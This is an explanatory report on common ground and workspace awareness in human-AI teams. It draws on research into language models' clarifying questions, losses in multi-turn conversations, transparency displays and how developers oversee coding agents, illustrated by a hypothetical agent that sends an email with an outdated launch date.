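Klein and colleagues found one failure so often that they named it the fundamental common ground breakdown. One person believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know it and doesn't realize they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first person then takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

Klein asked an associate to send "the presentation" to a colleague who was going to give Klein's talk in Vienna. She sent the slides, but Klein had also meant a separate file of handouts for an exercise. The colleague had received a file and asked for nothing more, so Klein assumed he had everything. The day before the colleague's flight, they discovered that he didn't have the handouts.

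The product lead made the same mistake about the agent. The lead believed the agent had read the notes, and it asked no question to suggest otherwise. An agent's silence is even weaker evidence than a colleague's, because an unprompted agent is silent regardless of what it knows.

Klein and colleagues use Clark's ladder of joint action to explain which inferences about a message's reception are safe. The receiver has to attend to the message, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Success on a higher rung is good evidence of success on the lower ones, so a corrected email would show that the new date had reached the agent. Inferring a higher rung from a lower one is risky, and the product lead did this by assuming that a file in the folder meant a corrected email.

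Machines can cause the same breakdown by dropping information. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots programmed altitude limits into the flight software and then had to change runway. A human copilot would have kept the limits, but the software deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Twelve of the other 14 realised too late to keep within the limits. An office team could be caught out in a similar way if an agent loses an instruction when its software summarises a long session.

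Klein and colleagues doubt that repeating an instruction back works well as a general safeguard. They argue that the associate would have described what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and then she would simply have asked. This objection matters less for an agent, because a team can easily have it repeat every instruction. Klein and colleagues prefer explaining the purpose behind a request, which would have helped the launch team more. Even if the agent had accurately repeated the request on the day it was made, it would still have given the date as the 10th. If the support manager had explained that customers would plan around the date, the agent would have had a reason to check it before sending.

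### Whether a model can share common ground

A sceptic may object that common ground consists of mutual beliefs and that a language model has no beliefs to share. Klein and colleagues report a related argument from William Clancey, who prefers to call agents "assistants". He argues that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project as well as a task. Klein and colleagues have some sympathy with this but keep the language of teamwork because it may help designers avoid unpleasant surprises.

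Clark's definition partly supports each side. "Has information" is broad enough to cover an agent with the date in its context window. But Clark also calls common ground a form of self-awareness. When he and his son look at a shell on a beach, he is aware of the scene and of himself looking at it, and he assumes his son is aware of it in the same way. People have much weaker grounds for assuming this about a model, so we can doubt the person's half of the mutual belief as well as the model's.

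Some accounts base common ground on shared commitments instead of beliefs, and *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Geurts, 2024) mentions more than one way to define shared commitments. For an agent, this mostly replaces one difficulty with another, because somebody has to answer for a broken commitment. In the launch team, that would be the support manager.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, also doubt that mutual belief is a sensible aim between people and language models. They warn that a model may seem to agree on a name by repeating its partner's words, without sharing a plan. Their test therefore measures what the pair can do together. One partner sees a target pattern, and the other has to find its four pieces among 24 and put them in the right places. If the pair can coordinate their actions and repair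 their mistakes, the researchers have evidence of common ground that doesn't depend on what the model believes. In their first study, with 40 people and the older model GPT-4.1, they found only some of the patterns familiar from human pairs.

Success in a single task doesn't prove that a pair has common ground, because each partner might have the right information independently. A stricter test, much like a CAST roadblock, would disrupt the common ground and check whether the pair restored it. For example, after the product lead and the agent had agreed on the 17th, a researcher could change the queued email back to the 10th. If pairs regularly caught such changes before the email went out, the support manager would have good reason to rely on the arrangement, whether or not Clancey is right about consciousness.

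## Do language models do the work of building common ground?

When the support manager asked for an email about the launch date, a new human assistant might have asked whether the 10th was definite, but the agent asked no questions. In 2023 researchers began counting how often language models ask such questions, and later experiments tested how failing to ask them affects the work.

### Counting questions and acknowledgements

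Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people in three kinds of recorded conversation: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave the model the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labelled the messages for three "grounding acts": clarifying questions, which check what somebody meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more information; and acknowledgements, which only signal understanding.

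| Share of messages, people / GPT-3.5 | Emotional support | English lessons | Charity appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% / 0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues found that the model's messages were, on average, 77.5% less likely to contain these acts. The gap varied a lot, and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. The definition of acknowledgement also excludes messages in which "I understand" is followed by advice, which lowers the measured rate for a model that writes this way.

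The model's timing was poor too. The researchers measured whether it used an act at the same points as the human expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the emotional support conversations, it scored 0.12 for follow-up questions and 0 for clarifying questions. Agreement between people was 0.36 and 0.48, so humans also often disagree about when to ask.

That study used simulated replies. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models and compared them with a dataset in which a person had played the assistant. Its main result is that the models were three times less likely than their own users to clarify and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. The models and the people playing the assistant both asked clarifying questions in 2% of their turns.

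The contrast is bigger in how often users corrected misunderstandings, which they did in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% of their turns with a human assistant. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The datasets cover different tasks, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a model would have to ask for clarification more often than a human assistant does, because it more often gets the request wrong.

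The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in these logs. They chose messages by what the user was likely to do next, such as correcting the model or asking it for more. The seven models they tested responded appropriately 23% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance. The models were right in 96% of cases where no question was needed and in about 2% of the others. Some of the labels are debatable. In RIFTS, the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, but many people would rather have a list of causes first and then narrow it down.

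### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort predicts that people will start with a rough request and fill in the details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models cope with this. They split 600 complete instructions into "shards" that each held one piece of information. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message.

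Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a single list kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting itself did little damage. In a smaller test with two models, spreading an instruction over just two messages was enough to lower scores.

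Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Someone who tries an agent with a few casual messages may therefore get a good result and expect the next attempt to go equally well.

Laban and Hayashi trace the problem partly to models answering too soon. A model that lacks a detail tends to assume one and write a full solution, then build on that solution when the user supplies the real detail. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they easily lost details from the middle.

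Those figures are correlations, since the models determined when to answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran an experiment. They replayed the same user messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as pass or fail, 51% of the failures became passes and 15% of the passes became failures. Some of those changes are due to chance, because a rerun can end differently anyway, and the average gain across all tasks was under three points out of 100. The models got much better at calling software tools but worse at writing code. Earlier replies can contain work the model needs as well as wrong assumptions.

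Repeating the instructions helps to some extent. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the shards came one at a time, 77 when the simulated user restated everything at the end of the same conversation, and 91 when all the shards came in one message with no earlier conversation. These scores fit the researchers' suggestion, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, to have the model summarise all the requests when a conversation goes wrong and then start a new one with the summary.

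### Do the models of 2026 still lose track?

Newer models still do worse in a long exchange than when a single prompt gives them complete instructions, though some lose much less. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop was 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna alongside the much older GPT-4o and found that Luna lost 14 points out of 100 and GPT-4o lost 19. Of the five models tested, Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but still lost 16 points, so a team can't judge how a model will handle a long exchange from how well it answers a single prompt.

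*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) reports an average loss of 36 points across eight models. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were exceptions on code, keeping at least 85% accuracy however the conversation went. The paper suggests recent work on coding agents may be the reason. Losses were larger for databases, tool calls and maths.

The same experiments included users who proposed a change partway through, which is closer to the launch team's problem. Accuracy fell by a further 6 points if the user went ahead with the change and by 8 if the user decided against it. Describing the change of mind in a single message lowered accuracy almost as much, which suggests that the models had trouble working out which version applied. The agent is therefore more likely to use the right date if the product lead tells it "The launch is on the 17th" than if the lead pastes in the discussion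 that led to the new date.

All these experiments used simulated users who gave one fact at a time, which few people do. However, the simulated users always supplied everything the model needed and stayed on topic. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse.

### A puzzle for one person and one model

In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, a Helper sees the target pattern and a Worker places the pieces. The 40 participants, half in each role, were each paired with GPT-4.1 and communicated with it only by text. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. The other Helpers had to rely on words to know how the puzzle was going. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces in new arrangements, so short names for the pieces would have saved effort.

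The researchers checked whether the final pattern matched the target exactly, and counted the words and names each partner used. They also had GPT-5.2 label messages as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a mistake or accepting what the partner said.

Only some of the results matched expectations from earlier studies of human pairs. As expected, pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board. In that condition, human Helpers also needed fewer words as the puzzles went on, and Workers asked for clarification less often.

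| | Expected from human pairs | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over four puzzles | Improves | No significant change |
| Amount of talk when the Helper can't see the board | Increases | No significant change |
| Clarifications and repairs when the Helper can't see the board | Increase | Decrease |
| Names for the pieces | Partners settle on short ones together | GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions, and people picked up its ID numbers |

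The result in the third row is the most worrying for a team. When the Helper couldn't see the board, pairs had more misunderstandings but did less to find them. Messages such as "done" and "ok" dominated, although more of the finished patterns were wrong. When one participant asked GPT-4.1, "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction. Even when the Helper could see the board, corrections didn't always last. One Helper told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

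The study tested only GPT-4.1, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models, prompts or interfaces could produce different behaviour. Each combination of role and view had ten people. The experiment had no human pairs of its own, and many of the earlier pairs had talked aloud, while these participants typed. The effect of the shared view is the firmest result, and its practical lesson is that people should be able to see an agent's work as well as its messages.

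### What training rewards

After learning from examples of good replies, many models go through preference training. A person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Raters tend to prefer a reply that answers at once to one that asks a question, because they don't see how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

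Shaikh and colleagues tested this explanation in their 2023 study by training a small open model, Mistral 7B. Learning from example conversations had no measurable effect on how well its grounding acts matched those of human supporters, but the match got steadily worse during preference training. In the preference data, 18% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones. The difference is modest, but it discourages questions throughout training. The test covered only small models and emotional support, so it doesn't show how much preference training contributes to the behaviour of today's largest models.

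*Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that developers train agents as "answer engines". It says that even newer methods, which reward a model for reaching a correct result, optimise how the model performs alone, so any skill at working with a partner is a by-product.

Developers can change training to reward a reply for its effect on the whole conversation, as in CollabLLM, a training method Wu and colleagues presented in 2025. A question that delays the answer can then score well if it leads to a better result. Poelitz and colleagues cite this work as evidence that collaboration improves when a model does more to build common ground. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems that arrived in pieces and had it keep a short running summary instead of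 the full history. Its accuracy over several turns improved significantly, including on harder maths and on long documents it had not trained on. This training helps a model combine what people tell it but doesn't teach it to ask for what they have left out.

### Why people let mistakes stand

Grounding requires both partners to contribute, and people seem to do less of it with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, which found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their partner was an AI system. Lindley and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2026), who found that people give models infrequent, low-quality feedback.

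This seems to conflict with the chat logs, where users corrected models far more often than they corrected human assistants. Both findings can be true, because the logs show corrections per turn but not how many mistakes users let pass. If a model makes many more mistakes than a human assistant, users can correct it more often and still ignore a larger share of its mistakes.

Participants in the puzzle study asked for clarification at first and then did so less, and Poelitz and colleagues speculate that this was because GPT-4.1 did not build on the answers. Somebody who has to repeat the same correction may sensibly give up and fix the result by hand. If the support manager rewrites the agent's drafts without telling it, customers get the right email, but the agent has no record of what was wrong and makes the same mistake next time.

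### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Models do ask questions when a request is obviously incomplete. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models in simulated conversations searched documents to answer questions that arrived in pieces. Requests for clarification made up 41% of the models' turns, and attempts to answer made up 44%. The 2% in the chat logs is therefore not a fixed limit.

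Requests that look complete are harder. *Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that models still produced ready-to-run output, such as code or a command, when a condition the user had set was not yet met. Letting them reason for longer helped only a little. Similarly, if the support manager told an agent to email customers once the product lead confirmed the date, the agent could send the email before the date was confirmed.

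Some evidence suggests that asking clarifying questions helps. Laban and Hayashi found that conversations went better when the model clarified or discussed the task before attempting a full answer. They also cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues on coding agents that had to fix software from incomplete descriptions. The agents solved more problems when they could obtain the missing details, but had difficulty recognising that anything was missing.

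Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve this. When Shaikh and colleagues did this in 2023, the share of GPT-3.5's messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, but the questions were still poorly timed. In 2025 they tried a more selective method, in which a second model predicted from the user's message whether a question was needed. This raised a small Llama model's score on RIFTS to 54%, more than twice the average of the models tested without it. The score reflects whether the model asked where the benchmark expected a question, but doesn't show whether users would have got better results or just more questions to answer.

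Lindley and colleagues suggest that agents should ask when the answer would change what happens next. By that standard, the launch agent didn't need to ask the support manager whether to write "Dear customer" or "Hello". But it should have asked on the morning of the 5th whether the launch was still on the 10th, since a "no" would have stopped the email.

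## How can people see what an agent has done, is doing and plans to do?

The launch email was in a queue before it went out, and anyone at the meeting on the 3rd who had looked there could have stopped it, but only the support manager knew about it. Researchers have studied this kind of problem since the early 1990s in groupware, software that lets several people work on the same document or drawing from different places. The others at the meeting lacked what these researchers call workspace awareness, up-to-date knowledge of what other people are doing in a shared workspace.

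### Awareness from the work itself

Dourish and Bellotti, in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (1992), criticised software that relies on people to report what they are doing. Some writing tools of the time required authors to describe their changes in a log or a message. Others gave each person a fixed role, such as reviewer, so that colleagues could guess what that person was doing. The writer does the work of reporting, but everyone else gets the benefit. The writer also has to guess what colleagues need to know, and may not send the report when they need it. Colleagues can learn from a role what kind of work someone does, but not the content of that work.

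Dourish and Bellotti preferred "shared feedback", in which the software automatically collects information about people's activity and shows it in their shared document. They analysed recordings of four groups of three designers, who worked in separate places over an audio or video link. Each group had 90 minutes to design an unstaffed post office in ShrEdit, a text editor that showed everyone's typing as it happened. The designers moved easily between working alone and discussing a single item, and one would often stop typing to watch the others. But they complained that they couldn't see each other's cursors. They found the editor's tools for finding or following a colleague clumsy and rarely used them, preferring to ask.

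The paper also suggested that a document could keep traces of past activity for people who arrive later. For example, a change bar, which is a mark in the margin beside altered text, could also show who made the change and what kind of change it was. Such traces suit a team with an agent because people are often elsewhere while the agent works.

One of Dourish and Bellotti's objections to reports is weaker for agents, since an agent can log every step without taking up a colleague's time. The other objections still apply, because somebody has to decide what belongs in the report and people have to read it. The agent's report may also be wrong, whereas a record the software makes of each tool call doesn't depend on the agent's account.

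### Bodies, objects and talk

*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) identifies three sources of workspace awareness, which it treats as a special case of situation awareness.

People learn what their teammates are doing by watching their bodies. When a captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees it without being told. Gutwin and Greenberg cite a study in which pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. They call this consequential communication, because the information is a by-product of the work.

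People can also tell what others have done by watching objects change, which Gutwin and Greenberg call feedthrough. At Calgary's air traffic control centre, the departures controller can't follow everything the arrivals controller does, but sees an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" and can infer the actions they didn't see.

The third source is talk, including talk meant for somebody else. Navigation teams on navy ships use an open audio circuit so that everyone can overhear everyone else. People laying out a newspaper page said things like "I'm going to cut this article" to nobody in particular.

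A software agent has no body, so its colleagues can't watch it work the way a flight crew can see the captain reach across the cockpit. They can see the files it changes and read its messages, but a designer has to build a substitute for visible movement, such as a status line that shows which file the agent has open.

### An experiment with a miniature map

Gutwin and Greenberg (1998), in *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support*, tested how much such a substitute helps. They had 20 pairs of people work on pipe networks in a shared drawing area four times as wide and four times as tall as the screen. Everyone had a miniature map of the whole area in a corner of the screen. For half the pairs, the map showed only the user's own position, and it updated an object's position only after somebody had finished moving the object. The other pairs had a "radar view", which also showed the partner's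 position and pointer, and showed objects as they moved.

| Task | Average time with basic map | Average time with radar view |
|---|---|---|
| One person leads the other to ten joints that need welding | 4.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| One person tells the other where to add six pieces | 4.4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| One person shows the other which pieces to copy | 3.1 minutes | 3.4 minutes (difference not significant) |

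In the welding task, pairs with the radar view also needed fewer words to give directions, averaging 99 compared with 221. Participants later tried the other map as well, and all 38 who gave an overall preference chose the radar view. Their ratings of how much effort each task took did not differ significantly between the maps.

The recordings suggest that the radar view helped because it showed mistakes sooner. With the basic map, a person giving directions usually learned of a mistake only after the partner had finished moving. With the radar view, they could see the partner set off the wrong way and correct them immediately. The copying task was different because people with the basic map could show a piece just as well by dragging it out and dropping it. Some pairs with the radar view also forgot they could point things out on it and described the pieces in words. The extra information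 therefore helped only when people used it and had no equally good alternative.

### Which displays answer these questions for an agent

Gutwin and Greenberg's framework lists what people want to know about a colleague in a shared workspace. Its questions about the present are who, what and where, and its questions about the past are how, when, who, where and what. Software can provide most of this information about an agent. One useful display is a diff, which shows exactly what text somebody has added or removed.

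| Question | What can answer it for an agent | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | | |
| Who is here, and who is doing that? | A presence marker, and the agent's name on its changes | The person who gave the agent the task |
| What is it doing, and to which object? | A live checklist or tool log | Steps that finish before anyone looks |
| What goal is this part of? | A plan | Any departure from the plan |
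| Where is it working? | The name of the file, channel or system | An overview, if it works in several places at once |
| Where is it looking, and what can it see? | A log of its searches and the files it has opened | What it took from them, and what it never opened |
| What can it change? | A list of its permissions | Which of them it is likely to use |
| **Past** | | |
| How did this object get into this state? | A diff and a version history | The reason for each change |
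| When did that happen? | Times in the tool log | Which of many events mattered |
| Who was here, where have they been and what have they done? | The full session log | A version short enough to read |

Gutwin and Greenberg point out that people can sometimes change things they can't see. The launch agent was in this position, because it could write to every customer but had not looked at the meeting notes. A log of the files it had opened would have shown the product lead that it had not opened the notes, although it takes more care to notice a missing entry than one that is there.

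People can do less with a live display when an agent works fast. In the radar experiment, people could correct a partner in mid-move because the partner moved at human speed. An agent may make several changes in the time it takes a colleague to read about the first. The National Academies committee says that when a system works too fast or handles too much data to follow, nobody should expect people to step in before an error occurs. They may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. For fast work, team members therefore depend more on records of what the agent has done and on limits they set beforehand.

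The launch email had the opposite problem. Once the agent had queued it, there was no activity to watch, so a live display would have shown an idle agent until the 5th. The team needed to see what the agent was going to do, and the framework covers little of this. Gutwin and Greenberg include the goal behind a current action but deliberately leave out questions about the future, because people can perceive the present and the traces of the past but have to infer what comes next. That made sense for human colleagues, who often keep their plans in their heads. An agent's plan often exists as text or as a scheduled task, so software can show it.

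### Showing what an agent will do next

The psychologist Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what such a display should contain. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes the model's three levels, which roughly follow Endsley's. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning and Level 3 the outcomes it projects.

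For the launch team, a Level 1 display would show that an email to all customers will go out on the 5th. Level 2 would add that the agent is sending it because the support manager asked for it, and that the agent is assuming a launch date of the 10th. Level 3 would add that customers will expect the product on the 10th. The product lead would have learned from Level 1 that the email existed, and could have seen the mistake at Level 2 without opening it.

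Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested these levels with people who directed a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant used three versions of the display. One showed basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included projected outcomes and uncertainty. When the display showed more, participants made better use of the recommendations and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

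Trust is useful here only if people also reject the agent's wrong plans. In the Army's series of experiments, people with more transparent displays were better at accepting the agent's correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones, according to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) likewise reports better team performance and more appropriate trust in user tests with two systems, including a robot that accompanies infantry.

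Other results were more mixed, especially for uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports two studies in which greater transparency raised trust only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty raised it no further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet they performed better and relied more on its key parts. A designer who asked users only whether they liked the display might have removed information that helped them. In another Army experiment, more transparent displays made no significant difference to people's answers to questions about the situation.

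These experiments differ from office work with an agent in two ways. Participants had to choose a plan, which gave them a reason to look at the display at the right moment, but nobody on the launch team had a decision to make on the 5th. The researchers also controlled what the display showed about the agent's reasoning, whereas a language model usually writes its own explanation.

The model now also covers information that passes from people to the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argues that teamwork needs transparency in both directions, so the agent must also be able to see people's plans and reasoning. In the launch team, that would mean showing the agent what the meeting had decided.

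### How developers keep track of agents

Software developers were among the first to give agents large amounts of real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identifies four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits and write instructions before the work starts, plan the work with the agent, watch it run, and review the result.

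The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Watching may have seemed pointless because corrections made during a run often failed. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The radar view was valuable because it let people correct a partner in mid-move, which these developers had much less chance to do.

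Developers put more effort into plans, drafting them with the agent, questioning its choices and splitting the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Several then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. This is risky because a plan shows the agent's goals but not the steps it skipped or added. Developers also accepted passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries of changes, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to having too much material to review, but acknowledge that some carry risks.

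One developer read and approved every line. In meetings, colleagues made decisions that relied on this person knowing exactly how the code worked, so skimming would have left the whole team less well informed. In Endsley's terms, this developer's job required that much detail. Developers building a prototype only for a demonstration were happy to let the agent run unchecked.

Twelve of the 17 people worked for the same technology company, and all were regular users of agents. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is why they could manage without watching the agents work. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so an agent may have made many more decisions by the time someone reviews its work at the end.

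*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later survey of software practitioners, found more variety. Of its respondents, 40.2% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. How closely people checked depended on the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent and time pressure. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver.

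Some newer interfaces build on developers' preference for plans. In Cocoa, which Feng and colleagues designed for researchers, the plan is an editable list inside a document, and the user can assign each step to a person or to the agent. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, participants found the agent easier to steer with Cocoa than with a chat interface, and Cocoa was just as easy to use. Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, also lets people edit the plan before the agent starts, and it can ask for approval before actions that are hard to undo. Both designs show one user what the agent plans to do, and Gutwin and Greenberg's framework leaves out the future. In the launch team, that user would probably have been the support manager, who already knew about the email.

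### Moving agent work into a channel

Slack Code, which Slack launched in August 2026, shows a coding agent's work to everyone. According to Nuñez, when somebody mentions an agent in a conversation, the agent opens a new channel for the project. Tabs in the channel show the diffs, a live preview of the software and a running plan. When the job is done, the agent archives the channel, which leaves a searchable record. A separate tab in Slack lists every agent session, with its current status and a button to stop it.

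This is close to what Dourish and Bellotti recommended, because colleagues can see the activity next to the work without anyone writing a report. People in the channel can also see each other's requests to the agent and its replies, much as navy navigators overhear one another on their open circuit. In a demonstration, a designer dropped a design file into the channel partway through a task and the agent used it. Anthropic's Claude Tag has a smaller display, a checklist in the conversation that the agent edits silently as it works.

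Slack's executives argue that working in the open will keep poor-quality work in check. That depends on colleagues looking at the work, and a product launch is weak evidence that they will. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, expects that everybody will soon work with dozens of agents at a time. Dozens of open channels may be no easier to follow than dozens of private sessions. The number of code changes Cognition accepts rose tenfold in a few months while its staff grew by about 40%, so there are roughly seven times as many changes per employee to keep track of.

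### The cost of looking

The main objection to all these displays is that each one takes attention. Lindley and colleagues point out more generally that awareness takes effort to share and to take in. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of survey respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so displaying more reasoning won't help in those cases.

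A display can also free up attention if it replaces something more laborious. With the radar view, people no longer needed long spoken directions, and the extra detail in Mercado and colleagues' displays did not increase workload. But those participants were following only one partner or agent and had no other tasks. Researchers have tested only a few choices of which details to show.

| What the display added | Who used it | Result |
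|---|---|---|
| A partner's position, pointer and moving objects | Pairs of people | Faster in two tasks out of three |
| An agent's reasoning, then its projections and uncertainty | People choosing between an agent's plans | Better choices and more trust, with no extra workload |
| Uncertainty | People managing uncrewed vehicles | Better performance, but the interface seemed less usable |
| A picture of the partner's puzzle board | People working with GPT-4.1 | More puzzles solved |

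None of these experiments compared a short checklist with a full tool log, and none involved a team whose members needed different things from the same agent.

For teams like that, the National Academies committee recommends fitting each display to what people in each role need to know, with optional filters that show them information meant for their colleagues. Gutwin and Greenberg add that a display can leave out anything that never changes. People understand information most easily when it appears where the activity happens, but Gutwin and Greenberg warn that they miss it if they are looking at another part of the workspace. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a shared map of goals, called Goal Terrain, that would show people and agents the progress towards each goal and the likely outcome. Goal Terrain is a concept with no test results so far.

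The launch team's lawyer could see a list of messages about to leave the company, and the product lead could see a list of every queued item that mentions the launch date. The engineer needs neither list. A researcher could test whether these separate lists work better than showing everyone the full log by giving each version to several teams, moving the launch date and counting how many teams stop the email.

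## When should an agent volunteer information and when should it wait to be asked?

A list of queued emails helps only the people who open it, but an agent can also message people directly. A warning to the product lead on the morning of the 5th would have stopped the launch email. But if the agent had also announced every draft, search and saved file that week, the lead might already have muted it.

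Researchers call giving information unasked "pushing" and getting it by asking "pulling".

### Why good teams push

People can pull information only when they know there is something to ask about. At the meeting on the 3rd, for example, the lawyer had no reason to ask whether an email with the old date was waiting. Pulling is also slower, because someone has to ask first and may have to stop work while waiting for the answer.

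Someone who volunteers information has to predict what a colleague will need. An engineer who finds a fault in the payment system tells the product lead straight away, knowing that the lead sets the launch date. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty found in 1999 that this kind of coordination distinguished high-performing human teams from low-performing ones. It matters most when everyone is busy, because a team that anticipates well spends less time on questions. The National Academies committee wants AI teammates to do the same, and thinks people will increasingly expect them to anticipate needs and offer back-up.

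### Ten teams with a software pilot

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested how well a software agent could take part in such exchanges. Teams of three, communicating by text chat, flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and knew the limits on speed and altitude, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer operated the camera. Ideally, at each target, the navigator told the pilot what was coming, the pilot and photographer agreed on a speed and altitude, and the photographer told both teammates whether the photo was good.

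The researchers compared three kinds of team, ten of each. In one kind, software played the pilot. In another, all three members were novices. In the third, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

Two observers labelled the chat messages. Researchers in this area count status updates, suggestions and planning ahead as pushing information, and questions about a colleague's status and repeated requests as pulling it.

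| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target (higher is better) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission / last mission | 5.5 / 5.8 | 14.2 / 7.4 | 17.9 / 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Team scores did not differ statistically significantly between the software and novice teams. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that teams with a software pilot did as well as novice teams over a whole mission but dealt with individual targets less efficiently.

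To measure team situation awareness, the researchers introduced roadblocks, such as a new target partway through a mission. A team's odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times higher with the experimenter as pilot than with a novice, and seven times higher than with the software. Success rates did not differ significantly between the software and novice teams. However, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) found in *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that teams with the software scored significantly lower on CAST, which tracks who tells whom about the roadblock. They attributed this to a lack of anticipation and coordination.

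Cooke and colleagues say the software teams pulled information (asked for it) more than they pushed it (volunteered it). Their counts suggest that these teams did less of both than the human teams, although they repeated requests more often. The human teams asked fewer questions as the missions went on, as one would expect if they were learning what their colleagues needed. The software teams asked equally few questions at the start and at the end. In 2017, Demir, McNeese and Cooke reported that pushing was more strongly related to team performance than pulling was.

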